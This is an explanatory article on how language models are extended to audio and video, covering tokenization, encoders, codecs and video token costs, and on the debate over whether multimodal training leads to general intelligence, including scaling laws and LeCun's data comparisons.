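# Why audio and video were expected to follow text on the path to general AI, and why critics reject that path

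## How a language model is extended to sound and video

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini grew out of such models, and their developers have since extended them to still images, sound and video. Researchers call each of these kinds of data a modality, and a language model that takes in more than text a multimodal language model. After the success on text, many researchers and company leaders expected the same approach to work on sound and then on video. Some expected this to lead to general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems as broadly as people can. Critics reject that path. They argue that general intelligence depends on a model of how the world changes and how actions affect it, and that a system can describe or even produce a video without one. Others think general intelligence depends on neither sound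 and video nor such a model. Much of the dispute depends on what a network receives when a developer adds video to it and what it then learns to predict.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which can be as short as one character or as long as a whole word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabularies often have well over 100,000 entries. For the Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words.

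Inside the network, each token number picks out an embedding, a long list of numbers that the network learned in training. Layer after layer transforms these lists, and at every position the network puts out a probability for each entry in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. Developers train it by feeding it real text and adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

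where xₜ is the token at position t. The loss is low when the network gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. To write, the program draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again.

Very little of this is specific to text. A model can be trained the same way on any data that a program can cut into numbered pieces. Because the layers work on embeddings, a developer can also skip the numbering and put lists of numbers from another network directly into the sequence, between the words.

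### Attaching an encoder, or mixing the tokens

Adding a modality takes less compute when developers keep a finished text model and attach an encoder to it. An encoder is a network, usually already trained on pictures or recordings, that turns its input into a latent representation, a list of numbers that leaves out some of the detail. The text model can't use these lists directly, so a small network called an adapter or projector converts them into the model's embedding format.

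*Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained an open model this way in stages. NVIDIA first trained only the vision projector, on 9.35 million samples of images with text, and froze everything else. Then it unfroze the text model and the vision encoder and trained them together with the projector on 86.3 million samples. It added sound next, again starting with the projector alone, and finally trained all the parts on all the modalities at once. This gradual schedule guards against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material wipes out older abilities. Alibaba's Qwen team had used much the same order a year earlier. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes keeping the text model frozen while training first the adapters and then the encoders.

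The other way turns everything into tokens from one shared vocabulary and trains one network to predict the next token, whatever its kind. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model of this type. Its vocabulary has 266,440 entries: the 131,072 text entries of its predecessor, 131,072 codes for pieces of images, 4,096 codes for pieces of sound and 200 reserved slots. This approach allows more kinds of training data. With an attached encoder, the network usually predicts only text, so it can learn from a picture only if words come with it. When pictures and sounds are themselves tokens to predict, the network can also learn from a photograph without a caption or a recording without a transcript. The first stage of the model's multimodal training partly used such material.

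Strictly speaking, a natively multimodal model is one trained on several modalities together from the start. Apertus 1.5 doesn't meet this definition, despite its shared vocabulary, because it began as a finished text model. Qwen3.5-Omni comes closer, although it has the opposite design, with separate encoders for sight and sound. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen team mixed the modalities from an early stage of pretraining, the long first phase of training. How a model represents its input and when developers add the new data are separate choices, and developers use the word "native" loosely for either. NVIDIA applies it to sound in Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, where the audio encoder was a late addition. Some models also combine the two ways of representing input. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that receives sound both as numbered tokens and as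 encoder output.

### Turning sound into tokens

A digital recording is a series of samples, which are measurements of the sound wave taken perhaps 16,000 or 24,000 times a second. A language model could treat each sample as a token. *Neural audio codecs* (Volhejn, 2025) describes a test of this at the French laboratory Kyutai, using a small network and 1,000 hours of audiobooks. The network could take in 2,048 samples at a time, or 128 milliseconds of sound, which is shorter than most words. It produced babble, and generating ten seconds of it took half an hour on a data-center chip.

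A neural codec shortens the sequence. Its encoder compresses each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, a quantizer replaces that list with the nearest entry in a learned table called a codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from the entries. The entry's number in the table is the token. A single codebook would have to be enormous to capture a voice well, so codecs use several in a row. The codec subtracts the chosen entry from the original list, finds the nearest match for the remainder in a second codebook, and repeats the process with each further codebook. Two codebooks of 1,024 entries each can distinguish about a million sounds. The drawback is that each stretch of sound yields several tokens.

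Kyutai's codec, Mimi, is a common choice. It runs at 12.5 steps a second with eight codebooks of 2,048 entries, according to *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks* (Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet, 2026). Specifying one of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits, so Mimi needs 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits a second, which agrees with the 1.1 kilobits in Kyutai's *Model Card for Mimi*. *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026) lists two other codecs that run at 12.5 steps a second and one that runs at 50.

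Kyutai trained Mimi's first codebook to carry what a speaker is saying. Volhejn kept only the first-codebook tokens of a recording, had a model fill in the rest, and got the same words in a different voice. Saloev and colleagues studied these tokens in recordings of more than fifty people reading the same two sentences. A given token matched one particular speech sound about 89 percent of the time, but each speech sound was spread over roughly six tokens, depending on the neighboring sounds.

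Codec tokens matter most for output. For input, many current models instead use an encoder and adapter, which produce lists of numbers that developers also call "tokens", although they don't come from a vocabulary. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni receives 12.5 of these a second and Qwen3.5-Omni receives 6.25. The Qwen models use two networks to speak. The first writes the text, and the second turns that text and the first network's internal representations into codec tokens. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) traced the codec tokens of the earlier Qwen3-Omni to Mimi's first 16 codebooks.

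A chatbot can talk without its language model being extended to sound. Volhejn points out that many voice interfaces in 2025 transcribed the user's speech, had a text model write the answer, and read it aloud with a speech synthesizer. The transcription leaves out the user's tone of voice.

### Turning video into tokens

A video is a series of still frames, typically 24 or 30 a second, plus a soundtrack. A model usually keeps a few of the frames, cuts each into small square patches and passes the patches through a vision encoder. In Nemotron 3 Nano Omni the patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so a frame of 512 by 512 pixels makes 1,024 patches, which the model merges four to one into 256 tokens. For video it also compresses every two frames into one, which halves the number of tokens.

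Google's Gemini models sample video at one frame a second by default. Each frame becomes 258 tokens, or 66 at the low resolution that is now the default for video, and the soundtrack adds 32 tokens a second.

Suppose someone films an hour-long lecture and the lecturer speaks 150 words a minute. That makes 9,000 words. The same hour then takes up very different amounts of room:

| Form of the hour | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour |
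|---|---|---|
| Transcript | about 3 | about 12,000 |
| Sound, Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder | 6.25 | 22,500 |
| Sound, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni's encoder | 12.5 | 45,000 |
| Sound, Gemini | 32 | 115,200 |
| Speech as Mimi codec tokens, eight codebooks | 100 | 360,000 |
| Picture only, Gemini, low resolution | 66 | 237,600 |
| Picture only, Gemini, high resolution | 258 | 928,800 |

The speech takes thirty times as many tokens as its transcript when encoded with a codec, and the high-resolution picture takes 77 times as many. These ratios show how much a model must process, but not how much it can learn from each version. The length matters because a model can only take in so many tokens at once. Gemini models with room for a million tokens can hold about one hour of high-resolution video. Qwen3.5-Omni has room for 256,000, enough for ten hours of sound but only 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame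 a second.

These counts assume that most of the video is discarded. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames in an hour. At one frame a second, the model receives 3,600 of them, or about 3 percent. This hardly matters for a lecture with slides, but a glass knocked off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so the sampled frames can miss the fall entirely. Google warns that the default rate may lose detail in fast action, and developers can raise it. Keeping all 108,000 frames, at 258 tokens each, would take about 28 million tokens.

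Some recent Gemini models have what Google calls an agentic mode, in which the model retrieves pieces of the transcript, sound or picture as it works on a question and can change the frame rate and resolution. Google reports up to 88 percent fewer tokens on long videos and about 7 percent higher quality, although the trade outlet PPC Land noted that the two figures come from different tests. The mode helps the model find the relevant ten seconds of a long recording, but the model still receives only samples.

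### Generating video

Taking video in and generating it are different abilities. A model that answers questions about a video puts out text and need not be able to produce a single frame. In diffusion, the usual way to generate video, developers add random noise to real clips and train a network to remove it. To make a new clip the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by a text prompt, so that all the frames take shape together and not token by token. (Qwen2.5-Omni uses a close relative of this technique, flow matching, to turn its codec tokens into sound.)

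The two abilities come from different training, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other. Neither kind of training, in its basic form, includes predicting what an action would do, which is what critics mean by a world model.

### One open model from end to end

Dozens of models now accept sound along with pictures. *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) compared 30 configurations, 14 of them open, including one with 816 billion parameters. The parts are easier to see in a much smaller model, Audio-Visual Flamingo, because its developers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland published their full method. *Nemotron-Labs-Audio-Visual Flamingo* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model processes a video with sound.

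SigLIP, a ready-made image encoder, processes each video frame at several scales and compresses the result into a short sequence. The program converts the soundtrack into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 pitch bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. It cuts the chart into 30-second chunks and passes them to an encoder derived from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Two adapters, each with two layers, then convert the encoded frames and sound into the embedding format of the text model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters.

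Next the program merges the audio and video streams in order of time, so that sounds and images from the same moment sit together, and marks each piece with its time. The user's question follows as ordinary text tokens. The text model then predicts the answer word by word, as it does with text alone. If the user wants speech, another network turns the words into audio tokens as they arrive.

Ghosh and colleagues trained the model on clips of up to 15 minutes within a limit of 32,000 tokens. For the longest clips, that leaves about 36 tokens a second for picture and sound together, roughly a third of what Gemini uses at its lowest setting. Their new training set covers about 240,000 hours of video through about 7 million captions and question-answer pairs. The text model learns to predict the words in the captions and pairs, and never has to predict the next frame of video.

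## The argument that audio and video lead to general intelligence

A developer can extend a language model to sound and video without expecting it to become generally intelligent. Some people did expect that, though few of them gave all their reasons in one place. Put together, the reasons come to six premises:

- P1: General intelligence includes competence in the physical world.
- P2: Prediction at scale works for any modality. A network that gets steadily better at predicting text as it grows will do the same with sound and video.
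- P3: Sound and video hold much knowledge that text lacks.
- P4: What a network learns from one modality improves its performance in the others.
- P5: Handling video well requires a model of how the world works.
- P6: Watching is enough to learn such a model. The network doesn't have to act.

If all six hold, a large enough network that learns to predict enough text, sound and video should become generally intelligent.

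Without P4, the argument is only about the physical world: general intelligence includes dealing with objects (P1), text contains too little information about them (P3), and a network can gain the missing knowledge by learning to predict video (P2, P5 and P6). P4 adds that a model that had seen the world would also reason better about things that have nothing to do with seeing, so sound and video would be worth adding even if P1 were false. Someone who thinks of general intelligence as pure reasoning can therefore ignore P1, P5 and P6, but still needs an answer to P4.

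P5 and P6 are easy to confuse, but P5 is about what a task requires and P6 is about what can be learned from the data. Passing a driving test requires knowing how a car responds to the brake, but that doesn't mean anyone could learn this from films of other people driving. If P5 is true and P6 is false, a network that learns only by watching video will never handle it really well.

OpenAI's Video PreTraining project, which used the game Minecraft, shows why P6 is tempting. OpenAI trained a network on a huge collection of videos of people playing, with no record of which keys they pressed. After further training, the network could craft diamond tools, which takes a proficient player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. But OpenAI also needed a small amount of labeled video from paid contractors, so the network didn't learn to play from watching alone.

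### Who expected general intelligence, and who expected a feature

In March 2019, one forecaster guessed that OpenAI would train GPT-3 on text and illustrating pictures, "but not audio and video". *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* counts the pictures as a wrong guess, because the GPT-3 that appeared in May 2020 was trained on text only.

In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, a report for MIT Technology Review, Hao (2020) described a secret OpenAI project to train a system on images, text and other data with massive computing resources. A small team had started on it, and people familiar with the plan told Hao that the leadership saw it as the most promising way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an annual staff vote, half the lab bet that AGI would arrive within 15 years. The report is good evidence that OpenAI's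 leaders expected general intelligence to come from combining modalities, but weaker evidence about sound and video, which the project's description covers only under "other data".

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after GPT-3 came out, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called text a "single impoverished modality", which is a short version of P3. Gwern also cited studies in which networks trained on several modalities formed better representations from less data, which is a version of P4. Under the broader hypothesis in the title, intelligence comes from simple units and simple learning algorithms applied to diverse experience, at a scale nobody had yet reached. Gwern thought text prediction was a big part of AGI, but not all of it.

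Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, expected much the same technology but gave it a smaller role. In his August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant models by 2022, "trained on images, video, maybe audio too". These models become parts of larger systems, which learn to act by playing games and turn into useful assistants by 2026, but general intelligence doesn't arrive within the period. The assistants did arrive roughly on time. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said that developers had trained agents on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead of games. He had overlooked the price of visual tokens, which makes playing a video game in real time "super expensive" for a model, with little revenue to gain. The move from chatbots to agents,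 a large step toward more general AI, therefore came mostly through work that a model can do in text.

The boldest public statement of the argument followed DeepMind's release of Gato, a single network for about 600 tasks, in May 2022. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* (2022), its training data included text, images and readings of joint positions and movements. Gato converted all of this into a single sequence of tokens, and used the same weights to chat, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm. DeepMind wanted to test whether it could train one agent for many tasks and then adapt it to more with little extra data. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* judged that DeepMind had succeeded, and noted that Gato hadn't lost the ability to hold a conversation by learning Space Invaders.

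That result is weaker than P4, which requires skills to help each other, not merely coexist. Loukides (2022) observed in *Closer to AGI?* that Gato generally did worse than models built for a single purpose. Gato's small size may explain this. The largest of DeepMind's three versions clearly beat the two smaller ones, but even it had only 1.18 billion parameters (adjustable weights), less than 1 percent of GPT-3's 175 billion.

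Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, saw that trend as decisive. "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" he wrote on Twitter, in a thread that The Next Web reprinted. He listed the remaining problems: bigger, safer and more efficient models, faster sampling, smarter memory, "more modalities" and innovative data. Solving them, he said, "is what will deliver AGI". This extends P2 to intelligence as a whole. New modalities are one item on his list, and he didn't single out video.

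The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Gato was still as unreliable as earlier models, brilliant at some moments and completely uncomprehending at others. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called scaling necessary but not sufficient. According to The Decoder, his list of missing abilities starts with learning how the world works "by observing like babies", followed by predicting how actions change the world, coping with unpredictability and planning in stages. LeCun therefore agrees with advocates of video that machines should learn by watching, but disagrees about what they should predict and whether watching is all they need.

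Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different kind of forecast, about products. When Bill Gates asked him for the milestones of the next two years, he answered, "Speech in, speech out. Images. Eventually video," and said that people clearly want it. He added that the most important progress might be in reasoning, since GPT-4 could reason only in extremely limited ways. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* covered the conversation in January 2024, though the two had recorded it before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman the previous November. His answer is no evidence that he thought video would bring general intelligence, and his remark about reasoning suggests that he was looking elsewhere for it.

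Google's position is harder to place. It introduced Gemini in December 2023 as a model built for several modalities from the start. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and leads Gemini's development, said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). His colleague Shane Legg was more hopeful, saying in December 2025 that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025). He meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, a standard that includes no physical test. Another DeepMind researcher, Adam Brown, argued against LeCun that scaling up next-token prediction produces a complexity that people perceive as understanding. These remarks support P2, or something near it, but none of them treats video as the key to general intelligence.

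### Why sound came before video

Altman put speech first and video last, and the number of tokens each requires largely explains the order. In Gemini, a video's images take two to eight times as many tokens as its audio, even at one frame per second.

Speech is also closer to text than video is. It consists largely of words in a single sequence, and a speech recognizer can turn it into text that a language model can already process. Video has no equivalent of a transcript, because a caption leaves out most of what is on the screen.

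In 2020, OpenAI released Jukebox, a music model that Gwern admired for its remarkably realistic voices and instruments, but its video experiments that year used clips of just 16 frames, each 64 pixels square. The team estimated that predicting the last frame of such a clip almost perfectly would take a model with about 10¹³ parameters and about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute. That is about 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and nearly three times its training compute.

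Not everyone expected the same order. Kokotajlo assumed video would come but was unsure about audio. Speech is also close to text, which counts against it as a source of new knowledge. If a recording of a lecture adds little to its transcript, P3 is weaker for speech than for video, although words can't fully capture tone of voice, music and everyday noises.

### Scaling laws for images and video

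The same OpenAI project gave P2 its first broad test. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained networks to predict the next token in images, video, pictures with captions and computer-generated mathematics problems. They used the same type of network everywhere, with small adjustments, and compared the results with GPT-3's on text. In each of the new domains the loss followed the same formula:

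L(x) = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the model size, the amount of data or the amount of computing used in training. Henighan and colleagues fitted x₀ and α separately for each kind of data. L∞ is the loss that remains however large x becomes, which they interpret as the entropy of the data, the randomness that no model could predict. The second term, the reducible loss, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. It shrinks by the same proportion each time x doubles.

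The exponent α determines how expensive progress is. To halve the reducible loss, a developer has to multiply the computing by 2^(1/α), which works out as follows:

| Data | α for computing | Computing needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 38 times as much |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 0.16 | 76 times as much |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 1,000 times as much |
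| Video, 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels | 0.14 | 140 times as much |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.17 | 59 times as much |

(Text is missing because even GPT-3's results didn't allow the team to estimate L∞ for it.)

The best model size for a given computing budget also grew at nearly the same rate in every domain, roughly as the 0.7 power of the budget, which the team hadn't expected. Four years later, *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) found power laws again in an image generator that works from coarse to fine detail, so the pattern isn't limited to models that generate images pixel by pixel.

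However, the tests were small and didn't include sound. The video collection totaled about 100 hours, split into 700,000 clips that averaged only half a second each. In the three rows for images, the computing needed for progress rises steeply with resolution. Henighan and colleagues thought that the computing needed for a near-perfect model might even grow exponentially with resolution.

### What a falling loss leaves open

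P2 therefore has good support as a claim about prediction. But the people who expected general intelligence also had to assume that the falling loss meant the network was learning what matters, and several findings make this uncertain.

The loss is an average over everything in the data. Most of a video frame is texture, background and noise, and a network can predict much of it by assuming that each patch will look like its neighbors and like the same patch a moment ago. Whether a cup tips over may affect only a few tokens. The loss is also a poor guide to how often the model's best guess is right. According to the fitted curves in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* for the finest level of detail, ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 26 percent but lowers the share of wrongly predicted tokens by only 1.5 percent. Wrong tokens needn't spoil a picture, since many are interchangeable.

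*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the slope of the curve for text from two properties of the text itself, before anyone trains a network. Tokens that are far apart are only weakly correlated, and a network needs more data to distinguish weak correlations from noise, so more data lets it use a longer context. If correlations fade with distance at a rate β, and uncertainty about the next token falls with longer context at a rate γ, the loss should fall with the amount of data at the rate γ/(2β). For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was measured at about 0.27 and β at about 0.94, which gives a predicted rate of 0.14, and the trained networks matched it. A smooth curve can therefore result from the statistics of the data and a network that is good at finding correlations, so a similar curve for video would not by itself show that the network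 had learned why cups fall.

Henighan and colleagues examined generality more directly by training models on mathematics problems up to difficulty level 10 and testing them on levels up to 19. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only to the extent that they also did better on the training problems. Models of different sizes with the same training loss did about equally well on the harder problems. Greater size did not further improve their ability to generalize beyond the training examples, which is much of what people mean by general intelligence. The models were small by today's standards and solved one-line exercises, so the results don't establish a limit on what later systems can do.

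However, when Henighan and colleagues trained their image generators further to name the object in a picture, the larger generators made fewer errors. This trend continued even where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. They concluded that much of the meaning in an image lies in the last few bits that a model learns to predict. If so, the slope of a loss curve can understate a model's progress as well as exaggerate it.

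The team used the captioned pictures for an early measurement relevant to P4, comparing how well each model predicted a caption with and without the picture. The best models got about 8 nats of information from a picture (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so a picture 32 pixels square was worth two or three words. When predicting pictures from captions, the largest models used about 10 percent of the information in the text, and the trend suggested that doubling this share would take about 3 trillion parameters. One modality helped predict another, but the benefit grew slowly with model size. Predicting a picture from its caption is also a much narrower skill than using what one has learned from pictures to reason better.

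### Whether general intelligence has to include the physical world

Whether P1 is true depends partly on what "general" means, but the answer determines how much the other premises matter. Benjamin Spiegel (2025) defends P1 most directly, in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*. He argues that a general intelligence must be general across all domains, including problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot, or preparing food. In his view, a definition that leaves these problems out describes something narrower and shouldn't use the word "general".

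Spiegel also argues that text can't cover the gap. Two people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper, because the game consists of symbols and the board is a convenience. But sweeping a floor or washing dishes requires some conception of the physical world beyond what people can say about it. A system that only manipulates symbols will therefore lack part of what it needs, however well it manipulates them.

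A paralyzed person can't sweep a floor either, and nobody concludes that such a person lacks general intelligence. This counts against reading P1 as requiring a body and the skill to use it. P1 could instead require only that a system understand physical situations well enough to say what will happen and what to do, as a paralyzed mechanic does when talking an apprentice through a repair. The argument for video needs this milder reading, because watching videos could perhaps teach a model what happens to a rusted bolt but can't give it a body.

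Spiegel accepts P1 but expects the multimodal path to fail. He thinks that encoding each modality separately cuts the connections between them, even if the results end up in one shared space. A single picture can have many correct captions, from the names of the objects to the mood of the scene, and a person can carry out one instruction with many different movements. He also points out that language and image models had huge amounts of existing data to learn from, while nothing comparable exists for bodies acting in the world. He would rather train systems that see and act from the beginning, and let any division into modalities emerge.

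*A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from decades of test results. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the theory with the test. The theory lists 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement and motor skill. The test has ten domains and leaves out those four abilities, but keeps visual and auditory processing.

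This definition requires sight and hearing but not physical skill. To meet the definition, a model must therefore be able to handle images and sound, whether or not they teach it anything else, and it must have the other required abilities too. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems tested in 2025 fell short because they were strong on knowledge but very weak on some basic functions, notably long-term memory. Training a model on more video would not obviously improve its long-term memory.

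LeCun rejects the question of whether audio and video lead to general intelligence, because he thinks there is no such thing, in people or anything else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, argues that people feel general because they can't see what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a program that beats him is not especially hard to write. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognizing things. This explains Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier for computers than locomotion. The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method works best on every possible problem. A system with finite resources gets better at some tasks by making assumptions that fit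 them, and those assumptions won't fit every task.

Hassabis publicly answered an earlier version of this argument, writing that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialize somewhat, but argued that a brain is general in the sense that its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said the same of AI models like Gemini. As for chess, he found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, since real brains can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

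The two sides agree about nearly all the facts here. They disagree about whether "general" should describe what an architecture could learn in principle or what it manages in practice. LeCun's answer weakens P1 less than it seems to. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, which means a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do tasks that people can't. Cooking, nursing and building are important, so the new goal still requires physical competence. The paper even criticizes Hassabis's definition because the word "cognitive" seems to exclude physical tasks. LeCun and Spiegel therefore agree that physical tasks should count.

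### The case that problems on paper are enough

The opposing view is that a system can be generally intelligent without physical skill, and that some already are. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal Nature, four academics at the University of California San Diego answered yes (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They assumed that people have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does as coherent but "too disconnected from most AI discourse". Their evidence came largely from language. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. Chen and colleagues also cited gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and theorems that language models had helped leading mathematicians to prove.

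The case became much stronger within the year. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, on November 20, 2026. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

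It was one of many such successes. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reported that the manuscripts came from an unreleased model and contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) noted that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved during six months of such results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

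These results refute the common criticism that language models can only recombine what people have already worked out. LeCun has endorsed a saying that paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes it as part of his case that current language models aren't intelligent. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it fits that description. LeCun's own test is stricter, since he asks for new problems solved without any prior training. These models had trained on a great deal of mathematics, but so had every human mathematician who worked on the problem.

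The results bear less on P1. Mathematics is the clearest example of what Spiegel classes as symbolic. It needs only pen and paper, and a computer can check the answer, which makes it unusually good training material. Spiegel could accept all the proofs and still ask whether the same model can tell someone how to untie a knot. Moravec's paradox also gives reason to expect a gap between the two abilities, with machines mastering proofs before housework.

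The proofs also don't show that text alone is enough. Claude accepts images too, and its mathematics could have benefited from them in the way P4 describes. But the proofs do make it hard to argue that a model must learn from large amounts of video before it can reason at the highest level. For anyone who counts such reasoning as general intelligence, P1, P5 and P6 no longer apply, and the remaining reason to add sound and video is that they might improve the reasoning further. For anyone who agrees with Spiegel or LeCun, a model that has helped to settle the most famous problem in mathematics may still lack what a child knows about cups and tables. The main question is then whether P3 is true. Its defenders say that video contains this kind of knowledge and text does not, and they often support this by comparing the number of bytes that reach a child's eyes with the number in a language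 model's training text.

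## Whether sensory data holds more to learn than text

The best-known comparison comes from LeCun (2026). In *World Models*, a lecture at ETH Zurich, he put a typical language model's training text at 20 trillion words, or about 30 trillion tokens. At roughly three bytes a token, that is about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibers, each carrying about one byte a second. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, so the fibers have carried 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has received about as much data through the eyes as the model received from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concluded that training on text alone will never produce anything like human intelligence.

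The 16,000-hour figure comes from LeCun's own slides. He used it for the first four years of life in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024), and credited it to developmental psychologists in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. It works out to 11 hours a day, which is plausible for a small child. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a Chinese report of a talk he gave in September 2026, gives 60,000 waking hours instead, which must be a mistake because four years contain only about 35,000 hours in total.

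### What the bytes measure

The Harvard slides used the same method as the later lecture and got a very different result:

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Bytes of text | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per second per nerve fiber | 10 | 1 |
| Bytes through the eyes in four years | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Child's data divided by model's data | 58 | 1.3 |

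In two years the estimated gap between the data a child takes in and the text a language model trains on nearly disappeared, mostly because LeCun lowered his estimate of the data each optic nerve fiber carries tenfold. The lower estimate is probably better. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch et al., 2006) used recordings from guinea pig retinas to estimate that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, or a little over one byte per fiber. But LeCun drew the same conclusion from both versions of the comparison, which suggests that his conclusion never depended much on the ratio between the two amounts of data.

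The size of a dataset in bytes measures how much storage it needs, not how much there is to learn from it. A recording of television static takes up more space than a film of the same length because it hardly compresses, yet there is nothing to learn from it because no part helps to predict any other. An hour of uncompressed video of a blank wall also takes up a lot of space but contains about one picture's worth of information. Useful data lies somewhere between pure noise and pure repetition.

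LeCun accepts that video is much more redundant than text, but calls this "a feature, not a bug". He argues that a network that learns by prediction needs data in which some parts help predict others, though he adds that there can be too much redundancy. This is a good argument for training on video, but it doesn't justify using byte counts to compare video with text, because it implies that a network can learn very different amounts from two collections of the same size.

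Counting tokens instead of bytes gives a very different result. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, counts one second of video as roughly 22 tokens of text. At that rate, a child's four years of waking sight come to 1.3 billion tokens, about 1/24,000 of the model's text. At Gemini's high-resolution setting of 258 tokens a second, they come to 15 billion, or about 1/2,000. These token counts leave out most of what reaches the eye, while the byte count includes a great deal that the child never uses, and nobody has found a fair way to convert between seeing and reading.

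Networks also have plenty of video to watch. LeCun himself pointed out that people upload about 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds around 10 trillion seconds of video, more than 100,000 times what a four-year-old has seen. In *Beyond Language*, a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Midha and Song (2024) discussed Luma's video generator Dream Machine, whose training video supposedly equals hundreds of trillions of language tokens. The source is an investor's page promoting a product, and the conversion is as arbitrary as any other. Still, developers could have matched the quantity of a child's visual data years ago. If a four-year-old understands the world better than a network that has watched far more, the reason must be how the child learns, what the child's brain starts with, or what the child can do besides watch.

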